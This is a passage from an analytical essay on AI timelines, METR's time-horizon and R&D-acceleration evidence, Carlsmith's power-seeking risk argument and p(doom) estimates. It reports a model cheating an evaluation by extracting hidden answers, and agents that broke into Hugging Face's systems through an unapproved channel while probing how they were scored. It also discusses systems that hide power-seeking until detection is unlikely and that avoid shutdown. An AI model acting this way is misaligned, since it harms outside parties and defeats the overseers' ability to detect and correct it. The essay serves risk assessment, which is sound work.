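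Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. In an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol published in June, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon is either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats such runs, and METR considers neither figure reliable. At a doubling time of 131 days, the difference equals about 20 months of progress.

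### From sixteen hours to a working year

Suppose that advanced AI means a model that can complete a 2,000-hour task, about a year's work for one person, half the time. If the horizon is now 16 hours and doubles every *D* days, the wait is

*D* × log₂(2,000 / 16) ≈ 7*D*

That is about 620 days if the horizon doubles every 89 days, 910 days if it doubles every 131, and 1,370 days if it doubles every 196. If the count starts in May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, the horizon would reach a working year between January 2028 and February 2030.

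The task length and the success rate are both choices. An employer might find a model very useful once it can handle a month's work, or might want it to succeed four times out of five. The three-hour 80% horizon that METR announced in spring 2026 is about a fifth of 16 hours, so requiring 80% success adds 2.4 doublings. Real work may also be harder than test tasks that take people equally long. The table shows what happens if this extra difficulty shortens a model's horizon by an illustrative factor of ten or a hundred.

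| Level required | Doublings needed | 89 days | 131 days | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month's work, 50% success | 3.4 | Mar 2027 | Jul 2027 | Mar 2028 |
| A year's work, 50% | 7.0 | Jan 2028 | Nov 2028 | Feb 2030 |
| A year's work, 80% | 9.3 | Aug 2028 | Sep 2029 | May 2031 |
| A year's work, 80%, horizon 10 times shorter | 12.7 | Jun 2029 | Nov 2030 | Feb 2033 |
| A year's work, 80%, horizon 100 times shorter | 16.0 | Mar 2030 | Jan 2032 | Dec 2034 |

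The projected date for AI to do a year's work at 50% success shifts by about two years depending on the trend chosen. With a doubling time of 131 days, applying both the stricter standard and the hundredfold correction shifts it by more than three years. People who agree about METR's data can therefore disagree about the date by several years.

Some work requires almost perfect reliability. If METR's curve keeps its shape, the 99% horizon is about 1/230 of the 50% horizon, and on the middle trend it would reach a year's work in August 2031. Nobody has checked the curve at a 99% success rate. METR says that checking it would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

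All these dates also assume that the doubling time stays constant. METR found that an exponential fits the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. But a change in the doubling time too small to show up in the data so far could shift the dates by years over 16 doublings. In the bottom row of the table, where the first doubling takes 131 days, the date moves from January 2032 to April 2029 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and to 2039 if each takes 10% longer.

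Todd says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect the doubling time to get shorter, because a system that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. The RAND review lists reasons progress might slow instead, including technical limits, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation.

### How far are test tasks from real work?

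METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can automate jobs. Its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can judge. The people METR timed also had no background knowledge of each task, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new employee could do in two hours than to what someone who knows the project could do. AI models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so even the hundredfold correction may be too small for some kinds of work.

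Witkin draws the harsher conclusion that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, partly because the tasks are unrealistic and partly because METR timed a small and biased sample of people. If those people took twice as long as typical experts on every task, the true horizons would be half as long as reported, but the doubling time would be the same and each date in the table would be only one doubling time later. The unrealistic tasks are a more serious problem, because AI may be improving quickly only on work that a program can score.

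METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) partly tested this by applying a similar method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. The horizons differed in length but grew exponentially in these areas too, which suggests that harder work delays the date without changing the trend. But these were still benchmarks, and many had less reliable data than the original study.

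In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published more direct evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which presents METR's newest measurements, including some on much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

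A plausible reason for this pattern is that developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which works well for code and mathematics but poorly where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. If judgment improves more slowly than coding, the gap between performance on tests and performance in jobs will widen as horizons grow. In that case, no fixed correction would be enough, and the dates in the table would be too early for any job that depends on judgment.

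Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued soon after the original study that it provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. It still provides little evidence about AGI, but the evidence against aggressive forecasts is now weaker because recent models have improved faster than the original trend of doubling every seven months.

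### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI systems help to build their successors, progress could be faster than any trend fitted to past data would predict. Until late 2026, most of the evidence for this came from AI companies' accounts of their own work, and outside researchers found it hard to interpret. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report from Anthropic and concluded that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its framing, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold gain in productivity very unlikely.

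Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. His result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the result.

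AI models working on their own, however, achieved little in one experiment. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 shortened the training time by about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Human contestants' work costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% reduction. The contestants had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, so few easy gains remained, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these models could replace researchers.

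The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have been surprising.

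thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main findings at length. On an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the following 12 months, but had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

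METR gave a subjective estimate that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, instead of twice as fast. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, most of the help came from AI assisting human researchers, which fits the weak results of models working alone on the speedrun. The article quotes METR as seeing signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

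In informal polls, staff gave a much higher figure, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The two figures are compatible, because if AI made people 12 times faster at 55% of the work that sets the company's pace and did nothing for the rest, the company would move only twice as fast. For example, researchers may write code in an afternoon that once took days, but still have to wait for a training run to finish.

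The doubling is less certain than the headlines suggested. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR's team was also not unanimous. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's own caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

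The result also depends on which models are included. thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Including Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a lasting change more plausible. But outsiders cannot test those models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, but accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check.

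The exact figure matters because Anthropic has promised stricter security and monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). In August the company said it had not reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, went further and said that, on her reading, Anthropic had reached "dramatic acceleration".

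Most earlier forecasts were lower. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies the automation of AI research, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. thezvi reckons that a doubling is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. He already expected short timelines, and his comparison covers one company on one measure, so it is weak evidence about whether the rest of the scenario will come true.

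His further argument, that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, goes well beyond the evidence. Full recursive self-improvement means that AI systems develop their successors without human help, but METR found an acceleration in work that people still direct. The tasks left to people require judgment, and AI was weakest at such tasks in METR's November measurements. A doubled pace would bring the dates in the table forward, but would not necessarily halve the time remaining, because the 89-day trend may already include some of the same acceleration.

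### What the evidence supports

Many of these forecasts' problems are common to the whole field. The RAND review finds that AGI forecasters, unlike weather forecasters, have no record of resolved forecasts to learn from, and that they also lack lasting benchmarks and independent checks on influential models. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, as METR's longest tasks nearly did, and developers' training data sometimes contain the test questions. The review calls for institutions independent of the AI companies to test the models that shape expectations. Language models largely drafted the review, and the researchers checked and revised it. It is also a broad survey of other people's work, so it is more useful as a guide to the debate than as further evidence about dates.

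Rapid progress is still well supported. Even at the slowest of METR's three doubling times, the time horizon grows about 3.6-fold each year. None of the known problems with the tests is large enough to explain its rise from four minutes to several hours.

The evidence also supports a substantial probability of very capable AI within about a decade. Every date in the table falls before 2035, including those with a hundredfold correction. These dates don't make such AI likely by then, because the trend may slow and judgment may lag behind coding. Someone who gives even odds that the trend will continue, and even odds that judgment will keep up if the trend continues, should put the chance at about 25%. LEAP's median expert is more sceptical but still gives AGI roughly a 20% chance by 2039.

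The evidence does not support a narrow range of dates for advanced AI. Claiming that it will arrive in 2027, or that it cannot arrive before 2040, requires confidence about the capability trend, the level of capability required, and the gap between performance on tests and performance in jobs.

The 5% per decade implied by Ord's 2020 estimate now looks too low for the next ten years. Figures of 25% and 50% are both defensible, and choosing between them changes the expected value of work on AI risk by a factor of two. That matters much less for deciding what to prioritise than the disagreement about what it costs to reduce the risk, where estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

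## If advanced AI comes soon, how likely is catastrophe?

The risk of catastrophe depends on more than when AI arrives, so a 50% chance of very capable AI within a decade does not imply a 50% chance of disaster. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years investigating AI risk for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on the subject. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he recalls that an early summary of the hypotheses his team was investigating was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". A timeline covers only the first of these, and AI could prove manageable or catastrophic whether it arrives soon or late.

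### Six steps to catastrophe

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He chose that year because he and many of his readers should expect to live until then. He considers systems that make and carry out plans, and that understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. They must also outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.

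Carlsmith gives each of the six premises outlined earlier a probability, assuming all the ones before it are true. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to do the same. Carlsmith published their figures in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
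| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
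| Product of all six | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith was least comfortable estimating how hard alignment would be. Developers select AI systems by measuring how well they behave, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives, so a system might behave well in testing and seek power later. But he also thought training systems strongly against visible power-seeking could help a lot, and that ordinary tests would reveal many problems before deployment.

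Carlsmith expected smaller failures to give people some warning before any that caused a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. He also expected less responsible developers to press ahead anyway, and others to follow to avoid being left behind. Even after a trillion dollars of damage, he thought humanity would more likely than not keep control, because people would be fighting back, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

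Now suppose that advanced AI is certain to arrive by 2070. Replacing the 65% with 100% gives

1 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 7.9%

The first premise was already more likely than not, so making it certain multiplies the risk by only about 1.5. If the other five figures stay the same, no change in the timeline can raise the total further.

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that powerful systems would arrive, that developers would have strong reasons to build them and that alignment would be difficult. They still estimated a far lower risk, because they doubted that failures would grow into a worldwide loss of human power. When Good Judgment asked them directly for the chance that all six premises were true, they gave 1%. If powerful systems were certain to arrive, that estimate would rise only to about 1.25%.

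Part of the gap is moral. The superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith, who gave 95%, regards this as largely a question of ethics that forecasting skill does not help to answer. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their figures to 0.5%. The superforecasters also seem to have expected much of the danger to come after 2070. Asked separately, they gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070.

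### What less time would change

The 7.9% figure is conditional on advanced AI arriving at any time by 2070, so it averages over early and late arrivals. An arrival around 2030 could change the probabilities of the later premises. Carlsmith kept his figure for alignment difficulty down partly because researchers might have fifty years to make progress. If advanced AI arrived in 2030, they would have had nine years from the time he wrote.

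He also argued that if AI capabilities improve very rapidly, society has less time to learn from failures and correct them, and a developer a few months ahead gains a larger advantage. This concern is about how fast AI improves rather than when advanced AI arrives, since it could arrive in 2030 after years of gradual improvement. But the two may be linked, because automating AI research could both bring advanced AI sooner and make it improve faster once it arrives.

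The table shows how much these effects could matter. The changes to the later premises are illustrative, and the figures for incentives (80%) and catastrophe (95%) stay the same.

| Assumptions | Arrival | Alignment is hard | Trillion-dollar failures | Disempowerment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5.1% |
| Certain arrival | 100% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 7.9% |
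| Certain arrival, 10 points worse on each later step | 100% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 14% |
| Certain arrival, 20 points worse | 100% | 60% | 85% | 60% | 23% |
| Certain arrival, 10 points better | 100% | 30% | 55% | 30% | 3.8% |

Raising the probability of each of three later premises by ten percentage points increases the estimated risk by a larger factor than making the arrival of advanced AI certain. A short timeline therefore leads to a high risk only if it also makes AI harder to align or control.

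In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares shortens Carlsmith's argument to three premises. He gives 85% to AGI arriving by 2070, 95% to alignment being much harder than misalignment, and 95% to disempowerment, which multiply to about 77%. He thinks most of humanity's chance of survival comes from having more time than he expects, and he would give much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

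Soares expects little warning because he thinks AI abilities can increase suddenly. A system that understands 90% of what it needs to build a decisive weapon does not have a weapon 90% as effective. Carlsmith replied that most technologies improve gradually. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and it took years of improvement before one could cross the Atlantic. If AI follows that pattern, people will see weaker versions of a dangerous ability before the full one.

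The early arrival of advanced AI would also have an advantage, because research on today's models would be more likely to apply to the dangerous ones. That could lower the figure for alignment difficulty, as in the last row of the table.

Carlsmith's estimate of the risk by 2070 had risen above 10% by May 2022. Shorter timelines alone probably don't explain the increase, because his original estimate would have been only about 8% even if advanced AI were certain to arrive by 2070. In November 2025 he wrote, without giving an end date, that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He explained that no developer had an adequate plan for superintelligence. The best plan he knew of was to hope the problem turns out to be easy, or to have weaker AI systems solve it quickly while companies and countries compete.

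None of these figures is stable, and the difference between 5% and 8% is small compared with how much Carlsmith's own estimates varied. When he tried low and high values for every premise in 2021, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

### Does multiplying the steps give too low an answer?

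The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks arguments with many steps tend to produce misleadingly low probabilities. His example, in *the multiple stage fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast for the 2016 Republican presidential nomination. Silver divided Donald Trump's path into six stages. After Trump had passed the first four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%. The 25% figure corresponds to even odds at each stage, which would give less than a 2% chance of passing all six.

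In a passage quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the late stages using his existing opinion of Trump, instead of imagining what he would think after watching Trump win the early ones. Readers of Carlsmith's argument could easily make the same mistake. To estimate the chance of disempowerment, they have to imagine a world in which AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage. People in that world have probably ignored earlier warnings, so they may be less able to stop a larger failure than people today seem to be.

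Forecasters may also avoid very high probabilities because they sound overconfident. Someone who never gives a premise more than 80% can't put the overall probability above 26% with six premises, or 11% with ten, however good the evidence is.

The superforecasters' answers suggest that this problem is real. Their direct estimate of 1% was five times the product of their separate figures. Multiplying medians need not give the median of the total, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Carlsmith tested his own figures by reducing the argument to three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, close to his original estimate, but he admits that he was by then too used to thinking in six steps for this to be much of a test.

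Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as each one takes account of the earlier steps, but splitting a claim carelessly makes the estimate too low. In a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith answered that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. The estimate can then be too high, because a vivid story about an AI takeover may seem likely when nobody has questioned each part of it.

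Another objection is that the six premises describe only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith agrees that his figures are a lower bound even for catastrophes that involve power-seeking AI. Somebody might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out other routes, including the one that worries MacAskill most, in which a small group uses obedient AI to seize power.

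One reviewer thought the argument wrongly focused readers on whether a particular AI system will disempower humanity. If many developers can build such systems, safety requires that none of them ever deploys a dangerous one, which may be much harder than making any single system safe. On this view, several of the later premises deserve very high probabilities.

A commenter on the *draft report* objected that a 5% risk implies about 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which he thought was far too confident. But that level of confidence isn't excessive in itself, since for most unprecedented events, people are rightly more than 95% sure that the event won't happen in any given fifty years. Whether AI is an exception depends on the arguments for each premise.

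Carlsmith also saw reasons his estimate might be too high. Detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody discussed. Most of the people he talked to about AI risk were friends and colleagues who already worried about it, and he suspected this affected his judgment in ways he couldn't fully correct.

### Would AI systems want that much power?

The premises about power-seeking rest largely on an idea called instrumental convergence. Whatever goal an AI system has, it can probably achieve more of it with money, computers and protection from being switched off. Many different goals therefore give a system a reason to seek power. Thorstad argues that writers who rely on this idea often fail to distinguish between three claims:

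- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to seek power.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim, which is much stronger than the others. More money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an AI system could find power useful without being willing to disempower humanity to get it.

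A common argument for the last claim is that developers will fail to give AI systems exactly the goals they want. Thorstad accepts that this will often happen to some degree, but a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not a threat to anyone. The argument works only if systems give almost no weight to human control, or care so much about something else that it outweighs everything.

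Thorstad finds the known examples unconvincing. An agent rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. These were very simple systems, and current language models understand far more about what people want. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and aimed only to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained why that would be wrong.

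This exchange shows that the model understood the moral problem, but it does not show that the model would act on that understanding in a different situation. Thorstad himself points out that a system planning to disempower humanity would have no reason to say so. Carlsmith adds that a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after deployment, until taking power was worth the risk of detection. He also does not think that badly written instructions are the main danger. He suggests that it is easy to tell a system not to take over the world, and harder to build one that reliably does as it is told.

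Carlsmith's wording also suggests a reply to Thorstad's objection, since his premises require only some deployed systems to seek power, and he adds up the power that all of them gain. Many AI systems could each take over a small part of the economy or government, without any of them aiming to rule the world, until people controlled almost nothing. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because if only a few systems misbehaved, the others might help people stop them. Nearly everyone would lose power only if many systems misbehaved or a few very strong ones did.

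### Can mathematics settle the question?

Because informal arguments have persuaded few sceptics, some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems will seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent moves between a fixed number of states and receives a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

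Here *V*\*(*s*) is the value of the best plan that starts from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and γ sets how much later rewards count. E is an average over the goals the agent might have. A state therefore has more power if, on average, it leaves the agent better placed to achieve these goals.

Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options usually have more power. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off or stay on and choose between outcomes A and B. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes. Switching off has the highest reward in two, and A or B does in the other four. If staying on gave the agent a choice of 99 outcomes, switching off would be best in only 1% of assignments. Turner and colleagues conclude that avoiding shutdown is best for most goals, and conjecture that agents will also tend to accumulate resources at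 others' expense.

Thorstad accepts the theorem but questions its relevance to real AI systems, because we can't learn which goals training will produce by counting the possible ones. By analogy, he could harm an old lady in many more ways than he could help her across the road, but that doesn't make him likely to harm her. He also thinks the conjecture is too strong, because an agent can avoid being switched off without disempowering anyone. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

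Thorstad then imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland had 900 states and the rest of the world had 99, the same counting method would imply that about 90% of goals favour going to Dreamland. That would give developers an easy way to make AI safe, unless a clever agent would realise that Dreamland is little different from being switched off. In that case, the number of states is not a good guide to the agent's behaviour.

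These are good reasons not to treat the theorem as a forecast. They weaken Carlsmith's argument less, because he deliberately avoided relying on mathematical models of this kind. They also don't show that training will produce agents with good goals. That remains an empirical question, and Thorstad's answer to it depends on expecting capable systems to learn human values reasonably well.

Thorstad thinks the weakness of these arguments matters for longtermism, because if the main argument for ranking AI as the greatest existential risk is weak, other causes such as poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive. How much more attractive depends on how far his criticism should lower estimates of the risk, and he gives no probability of his own.

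Carlsmith's original estimate already includes a good deal of doubt. His figures for alignment difficulty, trillion-dollar failures and disempowerment multiply to about 10%, so he thought developers would probably avoid disempowering humanity even if they had strong incentives to build powerful agents. If Thorstad's criticism justified cutting that 10% to 1%, the risk assuming advanced AI arrives would fall from 7.9% to 0.8%, still eight times the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill use.

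For someone who counts only people alive today, Thorstad's criticism could change whether work on AI risk ranks above GiveWell's charities. If $1 billion removes a hundredth of the risk, and losing power is as bad as dying, the two are equally cost-effective when the risk is between 0.23% and 0.36%. The 7.9% estimate would have to be divided by 22 to 35 to reach that range. A smaller cut to the estimate would be enough if many people would survive an AI takeover and live reasonably well.

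### What AI agents did in 2026

Thorstad wrote in June 2026 that no known example came close to the degree of misaligned behaviour the argument requires. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone's authorisation. METR investigated and reported in August that hundreds of agents had taken part, communicating through a channel that OpenAI had not approved. It concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

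The incident is much more serious than a bucket over a simulated agent's head, because capable agents acting together harmed an outside company in pursuit of a goal. It also makes GPT-4o's answer about tumours less reassuring, since agents able to carry out such an attack could very likely explain why doing so was wrong.

However, curiosity about how a test is scored is very different from a lasting desire for power. Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation are already working on attacks, so attacking a forbidden target is a smaller step for them than turning against people during ordinary work. The damage was also far below a trillion dollars, and nobody permanently lost control of anything important.

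The more surprising the attack would be if alignment were fairly easy, the more it should change someone's estimate. If a person starts with Carlsmith's 40% probability that alignment is hard, and thinks such an incident is twice as likely if it is, their 40% should rise to about 57%. This raises the total risk of catastrophe, assuming advanced AI arrives, from 7.9% to 11.3%. If such incidents were almost equally likely either way, for example because companies often run evaluations carelessly, the estimate should barely move.

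The attack might also make later steps less likely. Carlsmith expected serious failures to lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led countries to build fewer nuclear power stations. But like Garfinkel, he pointed to climate change as a problem that people had not solved despite early warnings. Misbehaviour might also not stay visible for long, because a system clever enough to see the benefits of power may also be clever enough to avoid getting caught.

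Developers estimate lower risk from current models, as Anthropic did for its July models. Those estimates are compatible with a high estimate for later systems, because Carlsmith's premises concern AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring great power, and that many organisations may be able to deploy. A company can contain a model it watches closely today but still lack a reliable way to control later ones.

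Evidence of lasting goals, which the July attack did not provide, might be a system that pursues the same unauthorised aim across unrelated tasks, hides it from its developers, and keeps it after they train the system to stop. Finding this repeatedly in the most capable models would be a strong reason to raise the estimates for alignment difficulty and disempowerment, even if advanced AI were still decades away.

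## Is the case presented with more confidence than the evidence supports?

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, publicly agreed with him about the danger. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Hubinger's personal estimate that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he thought today's chatbots posed little risk of extinction.

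The same week, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was "not unreasonable". He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." Yudkowsky and Soares are far more certain. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that humanity will go extinct if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

People in the field call such estimates "p(doom)", the probability of doom, although "doom" can mean several things. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects older estimates from well-known people. The table lists these with the newer estimates and two results from earlier surveys and tournaments.

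| Who | What happens | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | Over 10% |
| Hinton, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | About 10% |
| Hinton, earlier | AI takes control from people | None given | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | A catastrophic outcome | None given | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk | "Doom" | None given | About 20% |
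| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "Doom" | None given | 99.99% |
| Median AI researcher, 2024 survey | Extinction or lasting disempowerment | None given | 10% |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |

Several of these figures are close to 10%, but they do not confirm one another. A 10% chance that everyone dies by 2036 is a much stronger claim than a 10% chance that people someday lose control of AI.

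Hubinger's figure is also high compared with the arguments examined so far. If advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, his estimate requires a conditional risk (the risk if it does arrive) above 20%. If the chance of arrival is 25%, the conditional risk must be above 40%. Carlsmith's 2021 figures imply a conditional risk of about 8%, including outcomes in which people lose power but survive. Carlsmith has since raised his own estimate, but nobody has published a calculation that shows why the conditional risk should be three or five times that 8%.

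Newspapers sometimes make the claims even stronger. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* attributes the 10% to Anthropic's safety researchers in general and applies it to "this decade", which has only about four years left. The article correctly gives it as Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years.

### Sure of the danger, unsure of the number

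Someone can be confident that a risk is serious without being confident in any estimate of it. Fortune reported that Hinton, in an earlier interview, said the chance of AI taking over was very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%, and called his own figure of 10% to 20% a "wild guess". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% p(doom) inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear a level of risk at which they would refuse to board a plane.

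Suppose someone finds five estimates of the risk equally plausible: 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Her overall probability is their average, about 12%, even though three of the five are 1% or less. If she drops the highest estimate because of a good argument, the average falls to 2.8%. If she drops the next highest as well, it falls to 0.4%. That is 33 times lower than where she started, so she would have been wrong to insist on 12%. But it is still above the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill use, so she would have been right to take the danger seriously.

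Hinton thought that "pretty much all the experts" could agree on his range of 1% to 99% for the chance of an AI takeover. That goes too far, since a quarter of the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less. Some of them might still put the chance of a takeover above 1%, because people could survive one.

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a particular kind of AI will kill everyone if somebody builds it, and they can be certain of this without knowing when it will be built. An engineer can be nearly certain that a bridge built to a bad design will collapse, because a tested theory connects the design to the loads the bridge can bear. But no tested theory connects the way developers train an AI system to the goals it will have once it is smarter than they are. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves argue that developers grow neural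 networks instead of designing them, and so cannot inspect the networks' plans. If nobody can tell what goals a system will have, that is a reason to doubt any confident prediction of its behaviour, including the prediction that it will kill everyone. To be nearly certain despite this, they need the further claim that almost any goal would lead a superintelligence to destroy humanity, which Thorstad disputes.

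The case for prioritising AI risk doesn't depend on the conditional risk being as high as 95%. Raising it from 10% to 95% makes work on the problem at most ten times as valuable, and estimates of what such work achieves differ by more than a factor of ten.

### Probabilities without a track record

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI. In their 2024 essay "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", published in *AI as Normal Technology*, they ask how a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

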